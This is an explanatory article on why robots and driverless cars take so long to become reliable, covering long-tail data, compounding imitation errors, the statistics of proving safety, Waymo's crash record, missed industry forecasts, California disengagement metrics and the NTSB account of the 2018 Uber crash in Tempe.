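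Liu and Feng prove that if ordinary and critical examples affect the estimate equally strongly, including the ordinary ones makes its variance at least 1/ρ times what it would be with critical examples alone, where ρ is the share of examples that are critical. If one example in a million is critical, that is at least a million times the variance. The same setup implies that when critical examples become ten times rarer, a program that averages over all examples needs about 100 times as many to get an equally clear signal, while a program that picks out the critical ones needs only ten times as many.

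Liu and Feng acknowledge that the assumption of equal pushes is most plausible early in training. Ordinary driving should produce only small corrections in a network that already predicts it well, so the penalty late in training may be much lower than a factor of a million.

Training only on critical moments is difficult because they are hard to find. The network has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as from crashes. Danger usually comes from a combination of weather, road layout and several people's movements over several seconds, and there are so many possible combinations that even a huge dataset contains few examples of any one. Statisticians have methods for sampling rare events more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but the estimates can become very unstable as the number of variables grows. According to Liu and Feng, most tests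 based on these methods therefore cover only short scenes with few moving objects.

### How small errors grow in learned controllers

Many robots learn by imitating human demonstrations of a task. A network learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action from what the robot senses. If the policy makes a small error, the robot may end up in a position that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to err again. For example, if a car is trained only on good driving, its training data will include few examples of how to get back from the edge of the road.

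*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound of T²ε mistakes in a task of T steps for a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator meets. In the worst case, a single mistake leaves the robot lost for the rest of the task. A first mistake has a chance of about ε at each of the T steps and can lead to as many as T mistakes, which gives T × T × ε.

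If a policy has an error rate of one in 10,000 per step and a task takes 100 steps, the upper bound is an average of one mistake per task. If errors had no after-effects, the average would be one mistake per 100 tasks. Making the task ten times as long raises the bound a hundredfold, so the error rate per step would have to fall to one in a million to keep the bound at one mistake per task.

The bound assumes that the robot can't recover. Ross and colleagues show that mistakes grow only in proportion to T if the expert could recover from any single error within a few steps and the policy trains on the situations it reaches itself. Their method, DAgger, runs the policy, asks the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. It worked well in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. On a real robot, an expert has to label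 all those situations, and the early policies may break things while collecting them.

Text models may suffer less from this problem. A model choosing from a fixed list can pick exactly the right word, but when it chooses a continuous quantity, such as a force or an angle, it is always slightly off. Earlier theory had shown that errors in word-like choices grow at most polynomially with the length of the task, and sometimes not at all. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations, where a correction that steadies one destabilizes the other. This gives a reason for robots to lag behind text models regardless of how serious their failures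 are.

The proof covers worst cases and simple, smooth policies that learn from demonstrations alone. In the team's simulations, policies that produced varied actions did better, and those that also committed to four or eight actions at a time (action chunking) did better still. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies action chunking and varied demonstrations together.

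Chunking also has limits. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that policies do about as well if they choose a new action at every step but base it on an earlier state, so the benefit doesn't come simply from making fewer decisions. The paper also proves that errors under chunking can still grow exponentially, by a factor of at least about (k+1)^(H/k) over H steps with chunks of k actions. For 80 steps in chunks of eight, that factor is about 3.5 billion, compared with roughly 10²⁴ for the paper's worst case without chunking. No working robot's errors grow by either factor, so the theory explains why the remedies help but can't predict a robot's failure rate.

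Learned policies also go out of date as streets, products and habits change. If engineers fix each new kind of failure as soon as it has happened once, the long-run failure rate equals the rate at which new kinds appear. A large fleet then has fewer failures per mile than a small one, because every car gets the fix after one car fails.

Cars that share a model have the same weaknesses. If 1,000 cars each need help 1% of the time, independently, about ten need it at any moment. But if a power cut puts out a city's traffic lights and the model can't handle the outage, all 1,000 may need help at once. Koopman warns operators to plan for such surges, which can't be predicted from an average failure rate.

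### Choosing and generating rare cases

Developers can seek out rare events instead of waiting for them to turn up in their natural proportions. If they could collect exactly one example of each type, n examples would cover the n most common types, and the failure rate in the long-tail model would fall as 1/n^(a−1). With a = 2, one more nine would take ten times as many examples instead of 100 times. With a = 1.5, it would take 100 times as many instead of 1,000. Even with perfect selection, each nine would take more examples than the last at these values, but far fewer than it would without selection.

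The best mix of training examples depends on how many the developer can collect. Novikov works through a case with four types of situation that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of real use. With five examples, the best mix leaves out the rarest type. With 20, the best mix is close to equal shares and leaves a failure rate of 0.2%, compared with 2.4% for examples drawn in their natural proportions. This suggests that a project should concentrate on common situations at first and on rare ones as it matures. Novikov counts every failure equally, but a developer who also weighed the harm done would bring in rare, dangerous types earlier.

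*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which adding rare driving scenarios improved a model more than adding random ones. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes a large robotics study in which performance in unfamiliar settings improved roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects in the training data. Ten thousand demonstrations in one kitchen are therefore probably less useful than the same number spread over hundreds of kitchens.

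Simulation can supply rare cases cheaply and without hurting anyone, but their usefulness depends on how realistic they are. Chen and colleagues report that driving simulators often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, even after calibration on real data, largely because they model rare behaviour badly. Robots have a similar problem, which Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast". According to a December 2026 article in the Hindustan Times, a robot trained in simulation can perform spectacular moves but crash when it meets a kerb or a child that the simulation didn't contain. Programmers can add random kerbs to the simulation, but only if they anticipate the need for them.

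World models, which are AI systems that learn from recordings to generate an interactive video of a scene, reduce the need to anticipate every situation. Waymo and its British competitor Wayve already use them to train cars on outlandish situations. World models work best on new combinations of familiar things, such as the hand-held stop sign. They do badly on things missing from their training data, so somebody still has to record those in the real world. Koopman expects generated data to help but not to be enough.

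### Practice, spare sensors and safe stops

A robot can also learn by reinforcement, trying a task repeatedly and adjusting to what succeeds. Like DAgger, this trains it on the situations its own mistakes lead to, but it doesn't need an expert to label each one. As the robot improves, however, it produces fewer failures to learn from. At 600 picks an hour, a robot with a 99% success rate fails 100 times in about 17 hours, while one with a 99.99% success rate takes about 1,700 hours to fail as often. A hundred robots working in parallel would cut that to 17 hours, which is one reason companies want large fleets early. Irreversible failures are harder to learn from. No company can let a car hit pedestrians as part of its training, so developers have to rely on near misses and simulation.

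Extra sensors help when one sensor misses something that another detects. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss only one in a million. But if a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as heavy spray, both miss about one in 10,000, and the second sensor reduces misses by a factor of about ten instead of 1,000. A second sensor doesn't help when the car detects an object clearly but misinterprets it, for example by misjudging what a construction worker wants.

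In a 2018 talk, Koopman recommended having a much simpler program check the learned software's commands and intervene when they leave a region known to be safe, as a counterpart to the protective stop on an industrial robot. In a car, however, this program also needs the locations of pedestrians, which often come from learned perception.

The last safeguard is to recognise an unfamiliar situation and stop or ask for help. This is difficult because learned models tend to be overconfident about cases they haven't trained on. When danger is rare, most alarms can also be false. Suppose one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of those moments but also raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. It then gives about 111 false alarms for every real danger it catches. A car that stopped for all of them would be useless and might cause crashes.

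In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) used data with more than 10,000 ordinary cases for each critical one. Their system first discards the obviously safe cases, then trains a classifier on the harder ones and finally refines it on episodes that ended badly. It beat older methods at catching real dangers without raising too many false alarms, but they tested it only on a simulated moon lander and a simulated two-legged walker, both in settings far simpler than a street.

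### Does general knowledge shorten the tail?

In the long-tail model, each type of situation has to be learned separately, but people clearly don't learn that way. Liu and Feng point out that learner drivers usually train for less than 100 hours, which at 30 miles an hour is under 3,000 miles. Learners meet almost none of the rare situations in that time, and later handle many of them by using what they know about the world. Koopman describes slowing down for a dog that was standing oddly in the road, then realising that it was straining against a leash too thin to see. Driver training doesn't cover that situation, but a driver who knows about dogs can work out what is happening.

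Large pretrained models contain a lot of this kind of knowledge, which is why Patel expected later machines to need less time than cars did. Some new evidence supports him. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's language model Astra, which was not designed for physical work, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and a camera. The transfer is impressive, but this was a demonstration in which a bad brushstroke would do no harm.

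*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies deep networks trained on artificial data built from layers of rules, some common and some rare. The networks do more than memorise, yet in classification their errors fall at the same rate as in Hutter's model. When the task is to predict the next symbol, the analysis shows that a network can't deduce the rules behind rare features from the common ones. Rare cases may be easier to learn in real driving, since a rare object often obeys familiar physics, but learning a lot about common cases doesn't automatically cover rare ones.

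Pretraining could help in two ways. It might remove a fixed share of failures at every stage. If it removed 90% of them and a were 2, a developer would reach any given success rate with a hundredth of the data, so ten years of collection would shrink to about five weeks. Each additional nine would still take 100 times as much data. Alternatively, pretraining might make each fix cover more situations, so that each additional nine would require a smaller increase in data.

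None of the 2025 and 2026 studies above can distinguish these two effects, because none compared pretrained and untrained models on rare, dangerous situations as the data grew. With either effect, the decade that driverless cars needed would be a poor guide to how long the next machine will take, but only the second would also make the last nines of reliability easy to reach.

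## How can anyone show that a robot is reliable enough?

Each nine takes about ten times as many trials to prove as the one before, however easy or hard it was to achieve. Suppose a robot succeeds in a share R of its attempts and the attempts are independent. Its chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. If it manages such a run, its makers can claim a success rate of at least R with confidence

C = 1 − Rⁿ

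95% confidence means that a robot with a true success rate below R would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all n trials. The probability that the robot's true success rate is at least R may not be 95%, because it also depends on what one believed before the trials.

The success rate R that a run of n flawless trials supports satisfies Rⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln R ≈ −3. For a small failure rate f, ln R is close to −f, so n flawless trials support a failure rate of at most about 3/n. The table applies the exact formula to the picking robot from earlier, at 600 picks an hour, and to a household robot that needs five minutes per attempt, including the time to put everything back.

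| Flawless trials | Success rate shown | Picking robot | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 2 minutes | under 2 hours |
| 299 | 99% | 30 minutes | 25 hours |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 5 hours | 250 hours |
| 29,956 | 99.99% | 50 hours | 2,500 hours |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a 99% success rate from about 300 to about 470, and two failures raise it to about 630. Even a robot with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To be likely to pass, developers therefore need either a robot much more reliable than they claim or a longer test that allows some failures.

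An unreliable robot can have a long run of successes by chance. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. If its makers film five sets of 20 attempts, they have almost an even chance of getting at least one flawless set. Twenty successes on video are therefore weak evidence of reliability unless the viewer knows how many attempts the makers left out.

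### How many miles does a car need?

The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It treats each mile as a trial. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car that matches that rate completes 99.9999989% of its miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculation for reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles).

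| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries | Miles for crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is no worse than humans, if it has no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's failure rate to within 20%, if it is about as good as humans | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is better than humans, if it is really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

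Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires about 96 deaths, from (1.96/0.2)². A fleet with the human death rate would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to reach that number. After 11 billion miles, a car that is 20% safer than human drivers would have an 80% chance of passing a test of whether it is safer. After 5 billion miles, the chance would be 50%. If the car were only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles for the same 80% chance.

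Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour. That fleet would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving them before putting them on the market.

### What has Waymo's mileage shown about deaths?

Fleets now drive far more than the one in that calculation. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. By March 2026, Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week, over nine times the pace of RAND's imaginary fleet. It had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver) by the end of June, so it must have passed 275 million in early July.

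But those miles included fatal crashes. In January 2025, a person died in a San Francisco crash involving a Waymo car. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's filing with the federal regulator, lists the car's speed as zero. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports Waymo's account that another vehicle hit the rider less than a second later and drove off.

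At the human rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. If we count only these two deaths against Waymo, its true rate could be as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. The record therefore makes it unlikely that Waymo's death rate is several times the national rate, but doesn't show that it is lower.

Excluding both deaths because the Waymo cars apparently didn't cause them would bring the limit down to the human rate at 275 million miles. But the human rate also includes deaths in crashes involving a driver who wasn't at fault, and a fair comparison would exclude those too. If that halved the human rate, Waymo would need to drive 550 million miles without causing a death.

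The national figure is a poor comparison for other reasons too. It covers rural roads, motorways and snow, whereas most of Waymo's experience is on city streets in warm places. It also includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the average rate per mile. And it counts deaths, while a fleet's record usually counts the cars involved in fatal crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles of traffic, but each car has crashed after 100 miles. Comparing the two rates makes a fleet look worse than it is. Waymo advises against using a national average, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

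If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, proving it would take hundreds of millions of miles rather than billions. The human death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles. A car with a fifth of that rate would have a better than 80% chance of showing that it is safer within about 580 million miles. At four million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027. Showing a 20% improvement at that pace would take more than 50 years.

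### Why the evidence can be weaker than the formula suggests

These calculations all treat Waymo's cars as a single, unchanging system. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warned that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. If Waymo updated its software weekly, each version would drive about four million miles. If nobody was hurt, that would be just enough to show that the version matched the human injury rate, but only about a seventieth of the distance needed to show the same for deaths.

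Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. It also evaluates each new release separately before using it. Pooling is reasonable if most updates make small improvements. But if an update introduced a rare, deadly fault, the pooled crash rate would hardly change at first.

Trials on robots are often not independent. Suppose 300 flawless trials consist of 30 attempts on each of ten objects, and the robot always succeeds or always fails with a given object. The test is then worth only ten trials, and shows a success rate of only 74% on objects of that kind, instead of the 99% that 300 independent trials would show. Similarly, a million miles driven on the same few streets contain less variety than a million miles across a country.

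Test conditions can also differ from those in use. If the test doesn't cover 2% of a robot's real work, and the robot fails at half of that 2%, its overall failure rate is at least 1%. Running more trials under the same test conditions would not reveal these failures.

Koopman adds that human crash rates vary so much with circumstances that a company can choose a flattering baseline, for example by comparing its low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk driving. The baseline also changes over time, as when the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars protected their occupants better in crashes.

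### The limits of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before car engineers did. Aircraft control systems had to meet limits as strict as one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system against that limit. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take 114 years.

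Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined three possible shortcuts:

- **Extrapolating from past fixes.** In an earlier experiment, researchers had removed bugs from six programs one at a time and recorded how the failure rate fell. Butler and Finelli extended the trend to the level that aircraft need. Finding the last necessary bug would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.
- **Testing faster than real time.** For a slow system that handles one input a minute, tests at 1,000 times normal speed would cut the wait for the last bug to between 19 and 66 years. Flight control systems handle ten or more inputs a second, so they have much less room for such a speed-up.
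- **Running several separately written programs.** If the programs failed independently, a few moderately reliable ones could make a very reliable system. But testers would have to show that the failures really were independent, and at these rates that is as impractical as testing the whole system.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, partly by Bayesian reasoning, which combines prior beliefs with new data. Suppose an observer initially treats all failure rates as equally likely and then sees a system run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), so the chance that it will last another t hours is only one half. To be as confident in a ten-hour flight as the aviation limit requires, the observer would need to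 see ten billion hours without a failure, the same figure as before.

Human driving causes about one death per 92 million miles. At 25 miles an hour, that is one per 3.7 million hours, so the aviation limit is about 2,700 times stricter. A large fleet can drive millions of hours in a year, so Waymo may be able to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. But it can accumulate those hours only by operating on public roads, so the decision to deploy has to come first and rest on other evidence. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as results come in.

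### How to learn more from fewer failures

Events less serious than deaths can provide evidence of reliability because they happen often enough to count. Waymo's cars have had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected from its human benchmark. The difference is statistically clear, even though the deaths alone are too few to analyse.

Whether a safety result for injuries carries over to deaths depends on how the two are related. American drivers have about 70 reported injuries for every death. A driverless car could have a different ratio if it avoided ordinary collisions but occasionally misread a situation at full speed. Developers should therefore report both the number and the severity of the remaining crashes.

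Another approach is to simulate rare events deliberately. If ordinary simulated traffic produces a crash in one run out of a million, estimating that rate to within about 10% takes around 100 million runs. Importance sampling, one of the oversampling methods mentioned earlier, can reduce that number by making dangerous events more common. If sudden lane changes are 100 times as common in the simulation as on the road, each crash that follows one counts as a hundredth of a crash.

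*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that identifies which behaviour to simulate more often. It scores each run by how close in time the car came to a collision, so near misses provide information too. It then shifts the next round of simulations towards the conditions in the most dangerous runs, and repeats. In a motorway scenario, this produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as ordinary sampling. The system also ranked the dangerous situations by how likely they were in normal traffic, so engineers can see what to fix first.

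A twentyfold gain is useful, but by itself it lets testers demonstrate little more than one extra nine of reliability. Most of the speed comes from running simulations on many processors at once. O'Kelly and colleagues trained their traffic model on recordings of human highway drivers, which don't show how people react to a driverless car.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are good evidence about the mistakes people make, but they can't reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

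Bayesian methods let developers combine such results with road miles. Suppose earlier tests suggest a 10% chance that an update has introduced a fault that would cause one extra death every 10 million miles. After 30 million miles without a death, that chance falls to about 0.6%. If the starting estimate had been 50%, the chance would still be almost 5%. The starting estimate, or prior, therefore matters a great deal, and a company has an incentive to choose an optimistic one. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for the prior, and the tests behind it, before the miles are driven.

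Sequential tests save trials by letting the tester stop as soon as the results are clear. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a robot fails once in 100 attempts or once in 1,000, with a 5% risk of error either way. Under a standard design, the robot passes after 326 straight successes. Each failure postpones a pass by about 254 trials, and a robot that fails twice in the first 180 trials fails the test. The tester must fix these rules in advance, because checking an ordinary test after every trial and stopping at the first good result will pass too many bad robots.

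### What robot laboratories now measure

The Toyota Research Institute has applied several of these methods to robot arms. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, its TRI LBM Team (2025) tested whether policies pretrained on hundreds of tasks and then fine-tuned on one would beat policies trained on that task alone. The team ran 1,800 real-world trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition.

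The people running the trials didn't know which policy controlled the robot. They tested every policy, in random order, from one starting arrangement before moving to the next. They put each object back in place using a picture laid over the camera image. The team compared the policies' success rates with a sequential test and published the full range of plausible values for each rate. It also scored partial progress to distinguish a robot that almost slices an apple from one that never moves.

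Across tasks, the pretrained policies did better than the single-task policies and needed less new data. When the task was laying a breakfast table, a pretrained policy trained with 15% of the task's demonstrations beat a single-task policy trained with all of them.

The study was designed to compare policies, not to test whether they were ready for use. Its tasks were meant to be hard enough to give success rates of around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. If a policy succeeds in 25 of 50 trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Even 50 successes in 50 trials would only support a true rate of at least about 94%.

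When a second group of people checked about a quarter of the study's trials, they disagreed with the recorded success or failure 2.3% of the time. With that much disagreement, a laboratory couldn't distinguish a robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts from one that fails once in 100. The results also apply only to the networks tested because, as the TRI LBM Team notes, they don't capture variation between training runs. A retrained robot therefore needs new trials, as an updated car does.

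Some researchers want developers to report more than task success. Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, distinguishes evidence that a robot can do a task from evidence that an organisation can keep using it. A hospital robot may travel down a corridor perfectly but fail as a delivery service because it can't get access to the lifts. Ando, who works at Panasonic, proposes a short "deployment-evidence card" to accompany robotics papers. It would include:

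- how long the evaluation lasted and how many trials it had
- how often people intervened and how much work each recovery took
- how much setup and calibration the site needed
- what safety monitor and fallback the robot used
- which conditions the developers excluded
- whether they had tested the effects of an update.

Ando would have authors state what they had not measured. Ando would also treat safety, security and control of updates as separate requirements, so that a high success rate could not make up for a failure in one of them.

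The proposal is sensible but untested. To find out whether the card helps predict anything, Ando suggests checking whether robots with better evidence at the start of a pilot need fewer interventions later. Moving to new sites deserves particular attention, because a robot's hours at one site are weak evidence of how it will perform at the next. If a robot has worked at three sites out of three, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim that it would work at 37% or more of similar sites, no matter how many tasks it completed at each.

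## Why did driverless cars arrive later than forecast?

Since at least 2012, the makers of driverless cars have publicly predicted when the cars would arrive, so anyone can compare their forecasts with what existed by those dates.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | What existed then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google co-founder, September 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars within five years | September 2017 | Test cars, but no driverless service open to the public |
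| Brin, the same day | Self-driving cars are commercially available within a decade | September 2022 | Paid driverless taxis in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco |
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, October 2015 | People can buy one in about four years | Late 2019 | None on sale |
| Most car executives, as of 2015 | A commercial self-driving car is a decade or more away | 2025 or later | Driverless taxis in several US cities |
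| Ford, August 2016 | A fully driverless car works in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers |
| Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, 2017 | A large robotaxi service | End of 2019 | Test cars with safety drivers |
| Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None |
| Urmson, by then at his own company, 2019 | A few hundred or a few thousand driverless vehicles within five years | 2024 | Driverless taxis in four US cities |
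| Musk, 2025 | Tesla robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | Cars with safety monitors in Austin and with drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area |

Google co-founder Sergey Brin spoke at the company's headquarters when California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars there. eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder* quotes him as saying that people could "count on one hand the number of years" they would have to wait. Chea (2012), in *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported his ten-year forecast for commercial availability. The shorter forecast was wrong. The longer one was about right if taxi rides count as commercial availability, but too optimistic if Brin meant cars people could buy.

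Fortune (2015) contrasted Urmson's forecast of four years with car executives' forecasts of a decade or more. The executives were more accurate about cars for sale but too cautious about driverless taxis, which arrived in 2020. A taxi company can keep its cars inside a small operating domain, whereas a private owner expects a car to work almost anywhere.

Musk's forecasts were the furthest off. According to Stratechery's *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons*, Tesla had still not deployed any driverless cars by October 2024, five years after he forecast a million. Jacobs reports in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that by the end of 2025, Tesla's two service areas lay in regions with about 3% of the US population, and every car still had an employee inside.

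Urmson's second forecast, of a small fleet instead of a finished product, came true. He had been in the field for a decade when he made it. In the same interview, quoted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he also expected driverless cars to take 30 to 50 years to spread everywhere.

These forecasts are not a random sample. People repeat bold predictions more often than dull ones, and most of these forecasters had something to sell. The table shows that prominent insiders were often years too early, but not how often forecasters in general were wrong.

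### What had the forecasters seen?

Google's early results were impressive. Besides completing the ten 100-mile routes without an intervention, its cars had driven in ordinary traffic. steve.blog (2011) quotes Sebastian Thrun, then the project's leader, as saying that the cars had driven 140,000 miles and "people didn't even notice". In March 2012, Google released a film, since viewed 11 million times, of a car driving Steve Mahan, who is blind, around from behind the wheel. In the film's YouTube caption, *Self-Driving Car Test* (2012), Google mentions that the car followed a "carefully programmed route".

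By the day of Brin's forecasts, Google's dozen cars had covered more than 300,000 miles without an accident, by the company's count. That was weak evidence of reliability. A car with the reported crash rate of American drivers, about one every 530,000 miles on Kalra and Paddock's figures, would have a 57% chance of driving 300,000 miles without a crash, and one that crashed three times as often would still have an 18% chance. People also sat ready to take over, so the record reflected the car and its driver together. Even when the governor rode to the ceremony in a self-driving Prius, Urmson was in the driver's seat (Insurance Journal, 2012).

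The long routes were no stronger evidence, because a car that needs help once every 100 miles on average will still complete a 100-mile route about 37% of the time. If its team can retry, it will finish ten such routes in about 27 attempts.

### Why was miles per disengagement a poor measure?

Since 2014, California has required companies testing driverless cars to report each year how often a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or another safety concern. Journalists and investors ranked the companies by miles driven per "disengagement", as these takeovers are called. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles never designed the reports for such comparisons, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

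Waymo drove more miles per disengagement than Cruise in 2017, but by 2022 Cruise was ahead. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* gives Waymo about 5,600 miles per disengagement for 2017, and The Robot Report gives Cruise 1,214. For 2022, EnSilica's *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved* gives Waymo 17,060 miles and Cruise about 96,000 (nine disengagements in 863,111 miles). By this measure, Cruise had gained almost two nines in five years and was more than five times as reliable as Waymo, yet California suspended Cruise's permit a year later.

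Such odd results arose partly because companies had to judge which takeovers to report. EnSilica adds that eight of Cruise's nine takeovers were to prevent accidents caused by other drivers. That would leave only one in 863,000 miles caused by the car itself, which suggests that Cruise counted narrowly. Waymo has used two definitions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) defines a disengagement as any event that ends automated driving, while California's reports cover only certain safety-relevant ones. Apple's figure rose from one mile per disengagement to 118 in a year, according to Claims Journal (2020), while the company cut its test mileage sharply. Apple more likely changed what it counted or where it drove than improved the car a hundredfold.

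Driving on easier roads also raises a company's miles per disengagement. Suppose a car needs help every 20,000 miles in a quiet suburb and every 5,000 in a dense city. If it does 90% of its driving in the suburb, it averages 15,400 miles per disengagement. If it does 90% in the city, the same car with the same software averages 5,400. Waymo's score probably fell for a similar reason. Inside Autonomous Vehicles quotes an analyst who linked the fall to the company's increased testing in San Francisco. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that companies also chose different vehicles and testing strategies.

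The measure can even reward bad practice, because a safety driver can raise the score by waiting to see what happens instead of taking over early. The reports also leave out simulation, tests in other states and any service run under a deployment permit, so when a company put its best software into commercial service, its record did not include those miles.

Companies criticised the disengagement rate as a metric but still advertised their own results. Detroit News quotes Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, who in 2020 called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. In February 2021, another Cruise executive wrote that the company was proud of improving to 28,520 miles per disengagement. Waymo (2019) announced a 50% reduction in its disengagement rate, to one per 11,017 miles. A year later, it said on Twitter that the metric gave no relevant insight into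 its system.

Waymo took a better approach in its 2020 safety data. After each takeover, engineers simulated what would have happened without it and counted the cases that ended in contact with something. This distinguishes a nervous driver's unnecessary takeovers from real failures, although it depends on how realistic the simulated road users are. California has also moved away from counting disengagements. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the approval of new rules in April. The department had proposed collecting reports of hard braking, immobilised cars and system failures that affect driving instead.

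### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's output in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo travelling at about 44 mph, detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact.

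| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
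| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent movement and from a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to follow the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the object's recorded movement, so although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, it treated her as a new object after every reclassification. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

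Even when the software identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car did not brake hard. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed a one-second pause in which the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

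Rarity does not explain this crash. People cross roads between junctions every day, and Uber's fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times. The car also had enough room to stop, since it was 243 feet from the point of collision 3.9 seconds before impact and needed roughly 140 feet under Uber's own braking limits.

Volvo's automatic emergency braking might have compensated for the design's failure, but Uber's engineers had disabled it because Uber's and Volvo's radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

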